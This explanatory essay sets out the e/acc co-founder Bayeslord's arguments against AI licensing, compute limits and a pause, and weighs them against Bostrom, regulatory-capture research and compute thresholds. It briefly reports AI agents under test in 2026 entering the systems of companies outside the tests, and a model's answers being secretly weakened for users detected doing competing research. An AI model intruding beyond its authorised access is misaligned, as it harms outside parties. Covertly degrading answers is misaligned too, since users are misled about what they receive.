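# Bayeslord's case against AI regulation and for open models

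## Who Bayeslord is and which policies he was arguing against

Bayeslord is the pseudonym of a co-founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and whose supporters want technology, especially artificial intelligence, to advance faster and with fewer controls. In talks, podcasts and short posts, he argued against requiring AI developers to seek a licence and against rationing the chips they use. He held that society is safer when many people have capable AI than when a few do. His better-known co-founder, Guillaume Verdon, is a physicist and former Google engineer who posted anonymously as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in December 2023. The two usually appeared together, so it is easy to credit one with the other's words.

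The movement's name, effective accelerationism (e/acc), plays on effective altruism (EA), whose followers use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of them think advanced AI could cause human extinction. According to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, the name dates from 31 May 2022, when the Twitter user @creatine_cycle posted "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys" and tagged @zestular, @BasedBeff and @bayeslord. @zestular replied with the name. Verdon's announcement described e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that his peers' reactions included pleasure, criticism and bafflement.

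A newsletter with a ten-point definition came out the same day. Some accounts credit all four founders with it, but Know Your Meme credits only @zestular. That is probably right, since a later e/acc text refers to "the original post by Swarthy", which was @zestular's display name. The newsletter reproduced a tweet by Bayeslord from 30 May. In it he admitted to being a bit apprehensive, but said that "the train isn't slowing down" and that nobody could re-engineer the economy to avoid what was coming. "You cannot melt the GPUs," he added, referring to graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train and run most AI models. In this early tweet he argued that control was futile, without addressing whether it would be desirable if it worked.

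In early March 2023, Bayeslord gave his account in a Twitter Space, a live audio talk. According to diyhpl.us' informal transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, he said that he and Verdon had been riffing at three or four in the morning to audiences of five or ten people, perhaps twenty. They put a "joke label" on beliefs that many listeners already held, and the label went viral. They also kept their principles short and vague, at first unintentionally, because they didn't want to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument about AI risk took place. He said that "minimizing legibility helped minimize the attack surface area." They therefore left very little text against which to check what he thought.

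### What e/acc wanted

e/acc's supporters wanted faster growth, far more energy use, and artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) as soon as possible, without any single company or government controlling how it arrived. They trusted competition to guide progress better than any plan could, and many of them hoped that intelligence would spread beyond Earth, in human or machine form. Critics focused on this last hope. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) described the programme as speeding up AGI "by any means necessary" and concluded that the aim amounts to replacing humanity with machines, for anyone who takes the idea of AGI seriously.

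Bayeslord's own account was milder. On 12 March 2023 he and Verdon held a second Space with the musician Grimes, who thought that e/acc's jokes were frightening people. In the transcript, diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc*, Bayeslord describes the message as optimism that people can overcome the many challenges they face. He saw "nothing wrong with doing alignment work", which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He also called himself "pro interpretability", meaning that he supported research into what goes on inside a model, and praised the AI company Anthropic for its work on it. He complained that "people seeking power and regulation" had taken over the vocabulary of safety. His case against regulation was not a case against safety research, though the two may be hard to separate, since a regulator who wants to test a model needs the research.

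### The "Notes" of July 2022

The founders' most systematic early text is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, dated 10 July 2022, in which Jezos and bayeslord tried to derive a politics from physics. They described life as matter that has reorganised itself to capture energy, and evolution and intelligence as further forms of the same process. They also included capitalism because, they argued, it moves resources toward whichever companies and groups prove useful to civilization as a whole.

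The argument about government starts from a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher. As the *Notes* give it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members:

d*w̄*/d*t* ∝ Var(*w*)

Here *w* is the fitness of an individual and *w̄* the average. If all the members are alike, selection has no differences to act on and the population stops adapting. Jezos and bayeslord apply this to "meta-organisms", their word for companies, states and other organised groups. They argue that central authorities tend to suppress variance because a uniform system is easier to steer, which gives them more control in the short run but makes the system less adaptable later. One line in the text on Beff's newsletter comes close to applying this to AI policy: "over-regulating technologies suppresses variance and hence slows down progress". There they contrast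 their view with that of the "anti-AGI factions" of EA.

Bayeslord also argues that regulators rely on "simplistic and primitive" models of a chaotic system they can only partly observe. Even total surveillance would not solve this, because regulators would still have to reduce what they saw to terms a human can understand. Bayeslord adds that top-down control handles failure badly, because corruption at the top affects everything below and information degrades on its way up.

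It is doubtful how much of this applies to AI regulation. Fisher's theorem concerns heritable variation under natural selection, where fitness means success at reproducing. A company can be fit in the similar sense that it grows and attracts imitators, while pushing its costs onto everyone else, and preventing that is a common reason for regulation. Hardly anyone favours "over-regulating", so objecting to it leaves open how much regulation is too much, and the *Notes* offer no test for that. They also don't mention licences, chips or the release of models. The argument about knowledge is harder to dismiss, and it is the one Bayeslord returned to in his own voice in March 2023.

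Verdon probably wrote most of the *Notes*. They appeared on his newsletter, refer readers to "recent posts by Bayeslord" as if he were someone else, and attribute the movement's post-humanism (the view that intelligence should move to non-biological forms) to "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)". Because the byline is joint, it is fair to hold Bayeslord to the passages on control, but less fair to hold him to the post-humanism.

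### The record of his views

Most of the evidence is spoken. The longest policy discussion is in a talk from early March 2023 (the "March 2023 Space"). The other speakers included Verdon, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Amjad Masad, who runs the coding platform Replit. The transcript is dated 3 March, which fits Masad's remark that the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA had gone onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent that day.

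Both Space transcripts contain broken sentences and obvious mishearings, and the first labels some speakers only with question marks. In the second, Verdon appears to discuss a "shibboleth" meme that depicts a language model as a Lovecraftian monster with a friendly face, but he surely said "shoggoth", the monster's name. Elsewhere in the second, a line labelled "Beff" mentions Beff by name, so someone else, quite possibly Bayeslord, may have been speaking. Quotations from either talk are best read as close paraphrase, and an argument that depends on a single word in them is weak.

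On 11 March, between the two Spaces, Bayeslord and Verdon debated the AI entrepreneur Nathan Labenz for more than two hours on the podcast Moment of Zen. The topic list for the episode, *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, ranges from "Why AI safety is the wrong frame" to a comparison with nuclear power, but doesn't identify who took which position. "Upgrading civilizational infrastructure" was presumably Bayeslord's theme, since he had used that phrase in the March 2023 Space a week earlier.

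Bayeslord appeared on the podcast Upstream in December 2023 and February 2024. In the second episode, *Bayeslord and Nadia Asparouhova on Effective Accelerationism* (2024), he and Asparouhova, who writes about technology and its culture, discussed topics including the risks of AI and a "phase two" for the movement. The episode notes link to an essay in the online publication Pirate Wires and credit it to both guests. *What does E/acc stand for?*, apparently the same conversation on the sister show Moment of Zen, gives the essay's title as "The Ethos of the Divine Age" and calls it Bayeslord's article in one place and joint work in another. A view that appears only in that essay may therefore be Asparouhova's as much as his.

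Bayeslord also has a small newsletter. Its entry in the Reletter directory, *bayeslore*, lists five issues, some on subjects far from policy, such as meditation. The newest post listed opens with the wish that the future not be about "closed progress, closed models". The directory gives only the post's age relative to the day of the listing, so we can't tell where it falls among the policy events of 2023.

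### How far his views travelled

Andreessen's participation in the March 2023 Space is the clearest sign of how far these ideas had spread. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms. He said he was not sure whether he counted as "a full effective accelerationist". He explained his view that stagnation had been the great problem since the 1970s and that society should "slam the throttle forward", and asked whether that was e/acc. Verdon told him it was. Later Andreessen asked what the LLaMA leak would change over the next twelve months, and Bayeslord answered first.

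On 16 October 2023 Andreessen, one of the most prominent investors in the industry, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In place of footnotes, it ends with a list of "patron saints" whose work he recommends to readers. The list includes the handles of Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, alongside Friedrich Nietzsche and the accelerationist philosopher Nick Land. Being listed does not make Bayeslord an author of the manifesto, whose arguments are Andreessen's.

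Grimes told the founders that she had recently begged a powerful lobbyist not to push for top-down regulation, and that e/acc's own talk about the futility of stopping the train had alarmed people. Bayeslord had just said that he had not seen anything resembling accelerationism come up in such circles. He took her point to be that the movement's strategy might backfire and provoke regulation, and he asked whether that was her only objection. Her story is a secondhand account of one unnamed lobbyist, so it proves little, but if it is accurate, the movement's rhetoric was then working against its aims.

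### The terms of the dispute

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer tunes by training the model on data. If the developer publishes that file, the model is called open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and alter it, including training away any refusals the developer built in, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders use it through a website or a programming interface (an API), on terms the owner can change or withdraw. Speakers in both Spaces often said "open source" when they meant open weights. The two differ because a developer can publish the weights but keep the training data and code private.

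In this debate, licensing means requiring developers to get official permission before they train or release certain models. It is unrelated to the software licences that come with downloads. "Compute" is the industry's word for calculation and the chips that perform it, and a compute limit restricts who can buy the chips or how much calculation may go into training a model. A rule can combine the two, for instance by requiring a licence only for training runs above a certain size.

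Four policy events of 2022 and 2023 shaped the argument over such rules. Only the first came before the March 2023 Space.

| Date | Policy event | Bayeslord's statements |
|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2022 | | Tweet on the futility of stopping AI |
| 10 July 2022 | | *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, with Verdon |
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | |
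| 3 March 2023 | | March 2023 Space |
| 11 March 2023 | | Moment of Zen debate with Labenz |
| 12 March 2023 | | Space with Grimes |
| 22 March 2023 (after the Space) | An open letter asks AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months | |
| 16 May 2023 (after the Space) | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, calls for licensing before a US Senate subcommittee | |
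| 30 October 2023 (after the Space) | President Biden signs an executive order on AI, including reporting duties for developers of the largest models | |
| December 2023 | | First Upstream appearance |
| 9 February 2024 | | Upstream episode with Asparouhova |

Bayeslord's best-documented remarks on policy fall within ten days in March 2023, all before OpenAI released GPT-4 on the 14th, so none can be a reply to the pause letter, to Altman or to Biden. When someone in the March 2023 Space asked what the "decels" (e/acc's label for people who want to slow AI down) were actually proposing, Bayeslord answered. He said that export controls had already happened, that limits on GPUs had "been floated", and that people had "talked about" licences for training. He thought that EAs were still struggling to get American regulators to see that the subject mattered at all, and that no serious person among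 them expected the state to step in and shut AI down. At the time of the Space, nineteen days before the pause letter, the domestic licences and compute limits he opposed were still ideas circulating among advocates.

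## Why he distrusts central control of AI

Bayeslord worried about central control of AI before the movement began. In the March 2023 Space, he traced this worry to Nick Bostrom's philosophy paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He said he had taken the paper seriously when it came out, and that its proposals seemed more realistic after the pandemic. By the time he discussed it with Verdon, probably in January 2022, he thought "this kind of governance" was becoming plausible too fast.

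In the diyhpl.us transcript, Bayeslord summarises Bostrom's recommendation as "to impose a global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government". A panopticon is a prison built so that the guards can watch any inmate at any time. Bayeslord warned his listeners that he was "super paraphrasing", and the paper is much more guarded than his summary.

### What Bostrom argued

Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. We can't put balls back, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black one only by luck. Atomic bombs, for instance, need kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal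 and a battery had been enough, extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, which is roughly the world as it is, states can't watch people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, and no mechanism reliably makes countries cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Motives also vary so much that a few people, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

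Changing people's motives would not help much if a single person can do the damage. That leaves policing and global governance. Some black balls would require police who can intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. Others, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, would require an authority able to restrain states. As an example of what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what they do, and officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

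The panopticon and the world government are both in the paper, but Bayeslord drops the condition attached to them. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He claims only a "pro tanto reason" for more surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance". He also lists some dangers that Bayeslord could have raised. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government committed to a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show a better way. Bostrom would start with partial measures, such as closer checks on biotechnology laboratories.

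Still, Bayeslord had some grounds for alarm. Bostrom argues that waiting for a clear danger may mean waiting too long, because nobody can build reliable mass surveillance quickly. He considers building it in advance and keeping it on standby, and says this might be worth the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". Even one of his modest proposals would have bothered Bayeslord. Bostrom suggests that, instead of anyone being able to buy a DNA synthesis machine, a few closely monitored providers could sell synthesis as a service, much as a closed AI model is offered through an API.

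In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable and also warned against relying too much on governance. Bayeslord raised only the second objection. In the Space, he never argued that the urn holds no black ball, so he needed to offer some other protection against one. He proposed spreading AI capability widely enough for society to adapt.

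### Bankman-Fried and the "monopoly on AI"

Bayeslord feared that people with views like Bostrom's were getting the means to act on them. His example was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who gave heavily to effective altruist causes and Democratic campaigns before FTX collapsed in November 2022. Bayeslord saw a "convergence" between an idea of total control and a group with ever more money, and he suspected "too much likely implicit agreement" among those with power over AI and its regulation. He expected them to clamp down on a lot of technology fairly quickly.

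Later in the talk, Andreessen complained about a "priestly class of intellectuals" who would plan civilization's future from San Francisco or Oxford. "You forgot their monopoly on AI," Bayeslord added. He didn't elaborate, and the comparison with communism around the remark is Andreessen's. Bayeslord presumably meant that planners who also owned the most capable AI would be much harder to resist, because nobody else would have anything comparable.

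The "implicit agreement" is the weak part of the argument, because Bayeslord gave no evidence that Bankman-Fried, company executives or officials wanted what Bostrom had described. Someone can want limits on AI and still find Bostrom's tags appalling. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and fears that it could kill everyone, objected in December 2023 to this habit of treating opponents as a single camp. He pointed out that many of the people e/acc called "decels" favour nuclear power and almost every other technology.

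Bayeslord himself thought the danger had already lessened. He believed effective altruists had hoped to "take over the western governments" and that the fall of FTX had ended many of those hopes.

e/acc had influential supporters too. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* counts Andreessen among several powerful figures in the technology industry who embraced it. On 12 March 2023 Verdon still called e/acc's founders "just some anons on twitter" and described a "massive power asymmetry" in the effective altruists' favour, but nine days earlier Bayeslord had complained to Andreessen about concentrated resources. A rival elite wouldn't reassure someone who distrusts elites. But the fear of concentrated control doesn't depend on effective altruists being the main threat, and it is more convincing without that claim.

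### Planning for a system nobody can predict

Bayeslord also called Bankman-Fried "the embodiment of the decision theoretic fallacy", the belief that a clever enough person can plan far ahead and bet on remote possibilities. He thought would-be regulators of AI shared that belief, because they assumed they could write rules that would save the future without setting off a cascade of side effects that left civilization more fragile. He said planning might be manageable for tomorrow and perhaps next week, but he called the idea of planning over thousands or millions of years "laughable" and said it "doesn't work out mathematically".

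Verdon had just made a different argument. He repeated the point from the *Notes* that control suppresses the variety that progress needs, and concluded that slowing a system down and seizing control of it are "the same goal". He accepted that more variety brings "more potential for downside". Unlike Verdon's claim, which is about what controllers want, Bayeslord's would apply even to a well-meaning regulator with no wish for power.

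Bayeslord didn't supply the mathematics, but a standard result about chaotic systems shows what he may have had in mind. If an observer's picture of the present is wrong by a small amount ε₀, the error after time *t* is roughly

ε(*t*) ≈ ε₀e^(λ*t*)

where λ measures how fast the system magnifies small differences. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches some size Δ that matters, which happens at about

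*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀)

Because of the logarithm, better information adds little foresight. Measuring the present a thousand times more precisely extends the horizon by only about 6.9/λ. If civilization behaves like this, even Bostrom's tags would not let a planner see very far ahead. The theme came up again in September 2023, when Bayeslord and Verdon debated Liron Shapira, who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity. *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (Shapira, 2025) lists a chapter on "Chaos Theory and Prediction Limits". The chapter begins a few minutes after Verdon joins, so he may have made the point, not Bayeslord.

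However, control doesn't always require prediction. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and responds. A regulator who revises rules as evidence comes in does something similar, though more slowly. A fire code doesn't depend on knowing which building will burn. Bayeslord's argument does count against a rule that is fixed in advance and hard to repeal. But he said himself that the argument weakens as the horizon shortens, and a rule about the next few training runs is closer to his "next week" than to a million years.

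He also applied the argument unevenly. In diyhpl.us' transcript of the Space with Grimes, he says that requiring a licence to use an advanced chip would probably backfire, and that "it's easy to predict how". He may have been right, but someone who can foresee the side effects of a regulation can't also hold that the system is too complex for regulators to foresee anything. If the long run is unknowable, that counts against confidence in acceleration as well.

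Mowshowitz accepts a good part of the argument about knowledge. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a conversation with Labenz, he opposes laws that dictate how developers train their models. He argues that governments are too slow to undo a bad requirement, and that whatever technique a developer invents to get around a ban will probably be worse than the banned one. He would rather hold developers strictly liable, perhaps even criminally, when their AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it on purpose. He would tell them to "get it right" and let them choose the method.

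### Where competition fails to correct mistakes

Liability matters here because competition alone doesn't correct every mistake. Competition works when people suffer the consequences of their mistakes and have time to learn. A company that sells a bad product loses customers, and its rivals notice. But if the harm falls on outsiders, the company may never suffer for it.

Bostrom gives the extreme example of an action that saves each person who takes it a small fraction of their income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half the world. The catastrophe would result from each person responding sensibly to local incentives, which is the mechanism Verdon praised in the March 2023 Space.

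AI has already caused smaller harms to outsiders. In several cases in 2026, agents that AI laboratories were testing entered the systems of companies that had no part in the tests.

Grimes had raised a related objection in March 2023, when she told the founders that most people don't know what AI developers are doing and that none of them have consented to it. She also warned against being reassured by a few quiet days after a release, because someone who tried to kill her had arrived a year after her home address leaked. Bayeslord agreed that it was important to "consider risks" and said he thought nobody there would dispute it. His answer was decent, but it didn't address what should happen when a developer fails to consider them.

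Harm that nobody can undo is a harder problem, and here variety can make things worse. Bostrom notes that if many people can each take some action independently, the chance that at least one of them does so approaches certainty as their number grows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of *n* laboratories has a chance *p* of releasing something catastrophic. The chance of at least one release is

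1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1%, that comes to about 63% for 100 laboratories and over 99% for 500. Having many laboratories helps when failures stay local, because they can learn from each other's mistakes, but each extra laboratory adds to the danger when a single failure ruins everyone.

Labenz's side of the debate on 11 March 2023 probably included a version of this worry. Moment of Zen lists "Are we in the same position as neanderthals, before humans?" as one of the topics. Bostrom also mentions the Neanderthals, and thinks our species' better technology probably helped to drive them extinct. Competition did produce a winner in that case, but the losers had no chance to correct anything. Strict liability would not help much either, since no victims would be left to compensate.

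Bayeslord's best answer is that central control can also be irreversible. A bad company can go bankrupt, but a world government with total surveillance might last indefinitely, as Bostrom concedes. Each side can point to a worst case, so worst cases alone can't settle the disagreement. It depends on how likely each catastrophe is, and on whether some narrower control could prevent a technological catastrophe without making a political one possible.

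### The access restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026, actions by a company and a government within about two weeks of each other gave Bayeslord's fear of concentrated control its best support so far. The company, Anthropic, released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. Some restricted help with hacking and biological weapons. Another limited developers' use of the model to build competing language models, and Anthropic at first enforced it by secretly weakening the model's answers to people it detected doing such research. After protests, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it did this but kept the restriction, which it defended on safety grounds.

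The US Commerce Department then used its export-control powers to require a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos or Fable, even one who was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic responded by switching Fable off for every user.

A company had quietly decided which research its customers could pursue with its product, and one government order had led to a leading model becoming unavailable everywhere. Neither required a world government or a panopticon. People who had built their work on Fable had no copy to fall back on.

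The episode fits Bayeslord's political story less well. He had expected the people with power over AI to agree with one another, but here the government was restricting the company. The episode also doesn't show that every limit was a mistake, since help with hacking or biological weapons can harm outsiders. The shutdown wasn't permanent, and a later version of Fable was publicly available by November. In the meantime, officials in many countries had begun discussing how to secure AI that neither Washington nor an American company could switch off.

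## His case against licensing, compute limits and a pause

In the March 2023 Space, Masad asked about people who wanted to regulate GPUs, and Bayeslord sounded more worried about this than about anything else the "decels" were proposing. In diyhpl.us' transcript, he calls limits on chips and licences for training "a massive risk for the acceleration". He said chips were "the most fragile point in the whole stack" because they are so hard to make, and that anything in the supply chain could break.

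He named a risk to acceleration, so someone who wants AI to slow down could take the same remark as a recommendation. In the later Space with Grimes, he objected that such measures are impractical and likely to backfire, an argument that doesn't depend on wanting acceleration. But in diyhpl.us' transcript of that talk, he mentions a licence for Nvidia's A100 chip alongside sabotaging Taiwanese chip factories and hoping for a skirmish that destroys them. A legislature can amend or repeal a licensing law but can't undo the bombing of a factory, and he didn't explain why the two should fail in the same way.

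### Why chips can serve as a control point

He was right that a government could regulate AI most easily through chips. Anyone can copy a file of weights, as the LLaMA leak had just shown, and ideas spread even more easily. Chips are physical goods that officials can count, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of the chips used in training, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. A government with influence over any of these companies can affect developers worldwide, which is how the American export controls of October 2022 work. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

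Verdon feared that Nvidia would one day sell only to "priesthood approved orgs", and he wanted new kinds of hardware that would bypass the existing supply chain. Bayeslord agreed that there was "a lot of leverage to be had" there but didn't say what he would do with it. He joked instead that a regulator for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that makes up most of an AI model's computation, would leave "your algorithm" stuck "in phase 3 trials for a billion dollars". Phase 3 trials are the large, expensive tests that come before a drug's approval. His serious point was that a developer would have to spend a fortune before earning anything.

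Some of the people he was mocking share his distrust of regulation in other fields. In May 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark asked whether those who would leave AI to the companies would also abolish the Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of stopping AI, answered that he would support abolishing it. Mowshowitz, who reports the exchange in *AI #12* (2023), on his newsletter thezvi, thinks it would be foolish to regulate almost anything else the way he wants to regulate AI. He makes an exception because AI might kill everyone, and says that without this danger he too would oppose regulation. The disagreement is therefore more about whether AI could do enough harm to justify even a clumsy licensing agency than about how well such agencies work.

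Bayeslord's remedy was to "accelerate and just take action now as quickly as possible". He expected people to become attached to AI before regulators could do much. He said a randomly chosen American would see ChatGPT as a tool that might have helped with some writing or code, not as an "evil robot with red eyes" at the door. He thought its comforts might be almost enough on their own to make acceleration succeed. He may be right about the product's appeal, but people can like a product and still want rules for it, as most drivers do with cars. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a British survey in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI.

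### The pause letter

Bayeslord had said that no serious person expected the state to shut AI down. Less than three weeks later, the open letter of 22 March asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most respected researchers, signed it. Bayeslord underestimated what serious people would soon ask for in public, but he was right that it wouldn't happen. The laboratories carried on, and no government imposed a moratorium.

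There is no known datable statement by Bayeslord about the letter or President Biden's executive order of October 2023, though he may well have posted about both. Five weeks after the order, he took part in Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023). The episode's topics include "Overcentralization of AI" and "Decentralizing the AI supply chain", but the episode notes don't attribute views on these topics to any of the six speakers.

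Bayeslord presumably opposed a pause, but his arguments from March 2023 don't fit one very well. He objected most to planning over thousands of years, and the pause proposed in the letter was six months. The difficulty of enforcement would have been a better argument. Rivals would have to trust each other to stop, or someone would have to monitor large collections of chips, which leads back to the control over hardware he feared. Laboratories could also keep buying chips during the pause and train a much bigger model as soon as it ended. Supporters wanted time for safety research and for writing rules, but six months is not long for either, and a longer pause would need stricter enforcement.

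### How a licence could protect the largest companies

Critics of licensing often argue that it would help the companies it is meant to restrain. Bayeslord's allies made this argument more fully than he did. In the March 2023 Space, Andreessen argued that the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, had "backfired" and strengthened large incumbents. In the Space with Grimes, Verdon accused "oligopolists" of using the AI safety movement to obtain regulatory capture. Bayeslord contributed the joke about drug trials and the complaint that people seeking power had taken over the vocabulary of safety.

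The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of the theory in 1971. Applied to AI, the theory starts from the fact that much of a licence's cost is fixed. Every applicant needs lawyers, tests and paperwork, and a large company can spread the expense over far more revenue. The free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity makes this point in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* and expects licensing to consolidate the industry.

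Officials also need technical advice, and the leading companies employ many of the experts and can easily get meetings. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, came close to recommending capture in May 2023. He suggested that existing companies define "reasonable boundaries", since nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible, and that governments then base their rules on those boundaries. Such rules will tend to require whatever the incumbents already do, so a newcomer with a different method has to adapt or stay out. Econlib's *Beware Calls for AI Regulation* argues that OpenAI could then protect its profits by keeping rivals out "by government fiat" instead of improving ChatGPT.

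A fixed cost could burden a start-up far more than a large company. Suppose a licence costs $10 million and takes six months to get. A company that spends $10 billion a year on AI pays 0.1% of its budget and keeps selling its older models while it waits. A start-up has raised $50 million and spends $2 million a month on salaries and rent. It pays $10 million for the licence and $12 million in expenses during the wait, so it has used 44% of its money before it can sell anything. Investors who foresee this may never fund it. This applies only if the start-up needs a licence, and the main proposals of 2023 tried to avoid requiring one from start-ups.

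### What companies have actually lobbied for

If the capture argument is right, large AI companies should be asking for strict rules that smaller ones can't meet. Sam Altman appeared to do so on 16 May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that powerful new models should need a licence. Early in the hearing, Mowshowitz saw angry posts on Twitter accusing Altman of "rent seeking", or using the state to make profits he couldn't earn in the market. Senator Dick Durbin remarked that companies rarely ask to be regulated, but Mowshowitz noted some exceptions, including Facebook and FTX. The FTX example rather helps Bayeslord's case, because he had used the company's founder as his example of a dangerous planner.

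Altman's proposal was narrower than his critics implied. He wanted licences only above some level of computing power or, ideally, of capability, so that they wouldn't shut out newcomers or open-source models. Established companies also disagreed about what to regulate. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who testified beside him in the Senate, wanted rules for particular uses of AI and none for training. Mowshowitz also pointed out that Altman had no equity in OpenAI, though a chief executive can want his company to win without owning any of it. The economist Robin Hanson thought Altman's sincerity shouldn't matter much, which seems right because a sincere proposal can still exclude rivals.

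Altman's later conduct fits the theory less well. He returned to the Senate in May 2025 with executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft, for a hearing that Fortune (2025) describes as being about winning the global AI race. By then he had turned against licensing. Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* (2025) describes him as "opposing all meaningful regulation". OpenAI had more to protect in 2025 than in 2023, so if licences were mainly a way to keep out competitors, he should have wanted them more. It looks more as if he tried to shape regulation when it seemed likely and opposed it once he thought he could avoid it.

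Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), looked for a wider pattern by holding 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They define capture as policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest, including weak rules as well as strict ones that exclude rivals.

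Most interviewees didn't think American AI policy had been captured yet. The majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and some mentioned efforts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute threshold. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said companies influence policy by setting its agenda, and in 13 they mentioned direct advocacy. Wei and colleagues also question whether some corporate complaints about capture are sincere, including those from Andreessen and his firm. Andreessen may still be right about the GDPR, but his firm invests in the start-ups that licensing would burden.

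For a study by Birhane and colleagues, seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. They used these discussions and earlier research to list 27 mechanisms of capture. They refined the list on 25 news articles and then applied it to 75 Reuters articles published around three AI summits and the negotiations over the AI Act. They counted 249 instances of these mechanisms across the 100 articles. Disregard for existing laws made up 17% of the instances, and self-serving interpretations of those laws made up 14%. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

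Those results suggest that companies mostly try to escape rules, but the numbers should be read with caution. The first 25 articles came from a pool that the researchers chose because it concerned capture. Lobbying appears in 40% of those and in only 3% of the Reuters articles. Two people read each article, and before they conferred, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in just 21 of the 100. Birhane and colleagues say that they don't measure how much capture occurs. They also treat "regulation stifles innovation" as a story that companies use to justify capture, so their data might not distinguish an honest critic of licensing from a company's lobbyist.

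Neither study can show what companies want in private, but together with Altman's reversal they suggest that the version of capture e/acc's founders feared is the less common one. A company can also seek both kinds of rule by asking for lighter duties on itself and heavier ones on someone else. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, for example, described an attempt to move obligations from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that use them.

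### The case for a threshold

Supporters of licensing think that some models are too dangerous to check only after release. In a comment on Biden's order included in Mowshowitz's *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023), the policy economist Samuel Hammond argued that rules for particular uses can't cover abilities that nobody predicted, especially in systems that do many different things. Mowshowitz adds that regulating uses could require far more monitoring, because someone would have to check every request to every capable model. A rule about training would only require monitoring large concentrations of chips. Anyone who shares Bayeslord's fear of surveillance has a reason to take this argument seriously.

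A threshold also answers much of the worry about small companies. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* describes the difficulty: a broad definition burdens small organisations with harmless models, and a narrow one lets dangerous models through. Biden's order drew the line at 10^26 operations, meaning individual steps of arithmetic during training. A common rule of thumb for language models is

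*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with a trillion weights would reach the line after about 17 trillion tokens. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's leading chip of 2023 achieved in practice, 10,000 chips would need more than nine months. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs about $140 million.

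If the hypothetical $10 million licence applied only above this line, it would add at most about 7% to the computing bill of anyone who needed it. The start-up with $50 million wouldn't need it. The company most at risk would be a growing challenger about to cross the line, for whom six months' delay could matter more than the fee. That would hurt competition, because such a challenger is also the most likely to threaten the giants.

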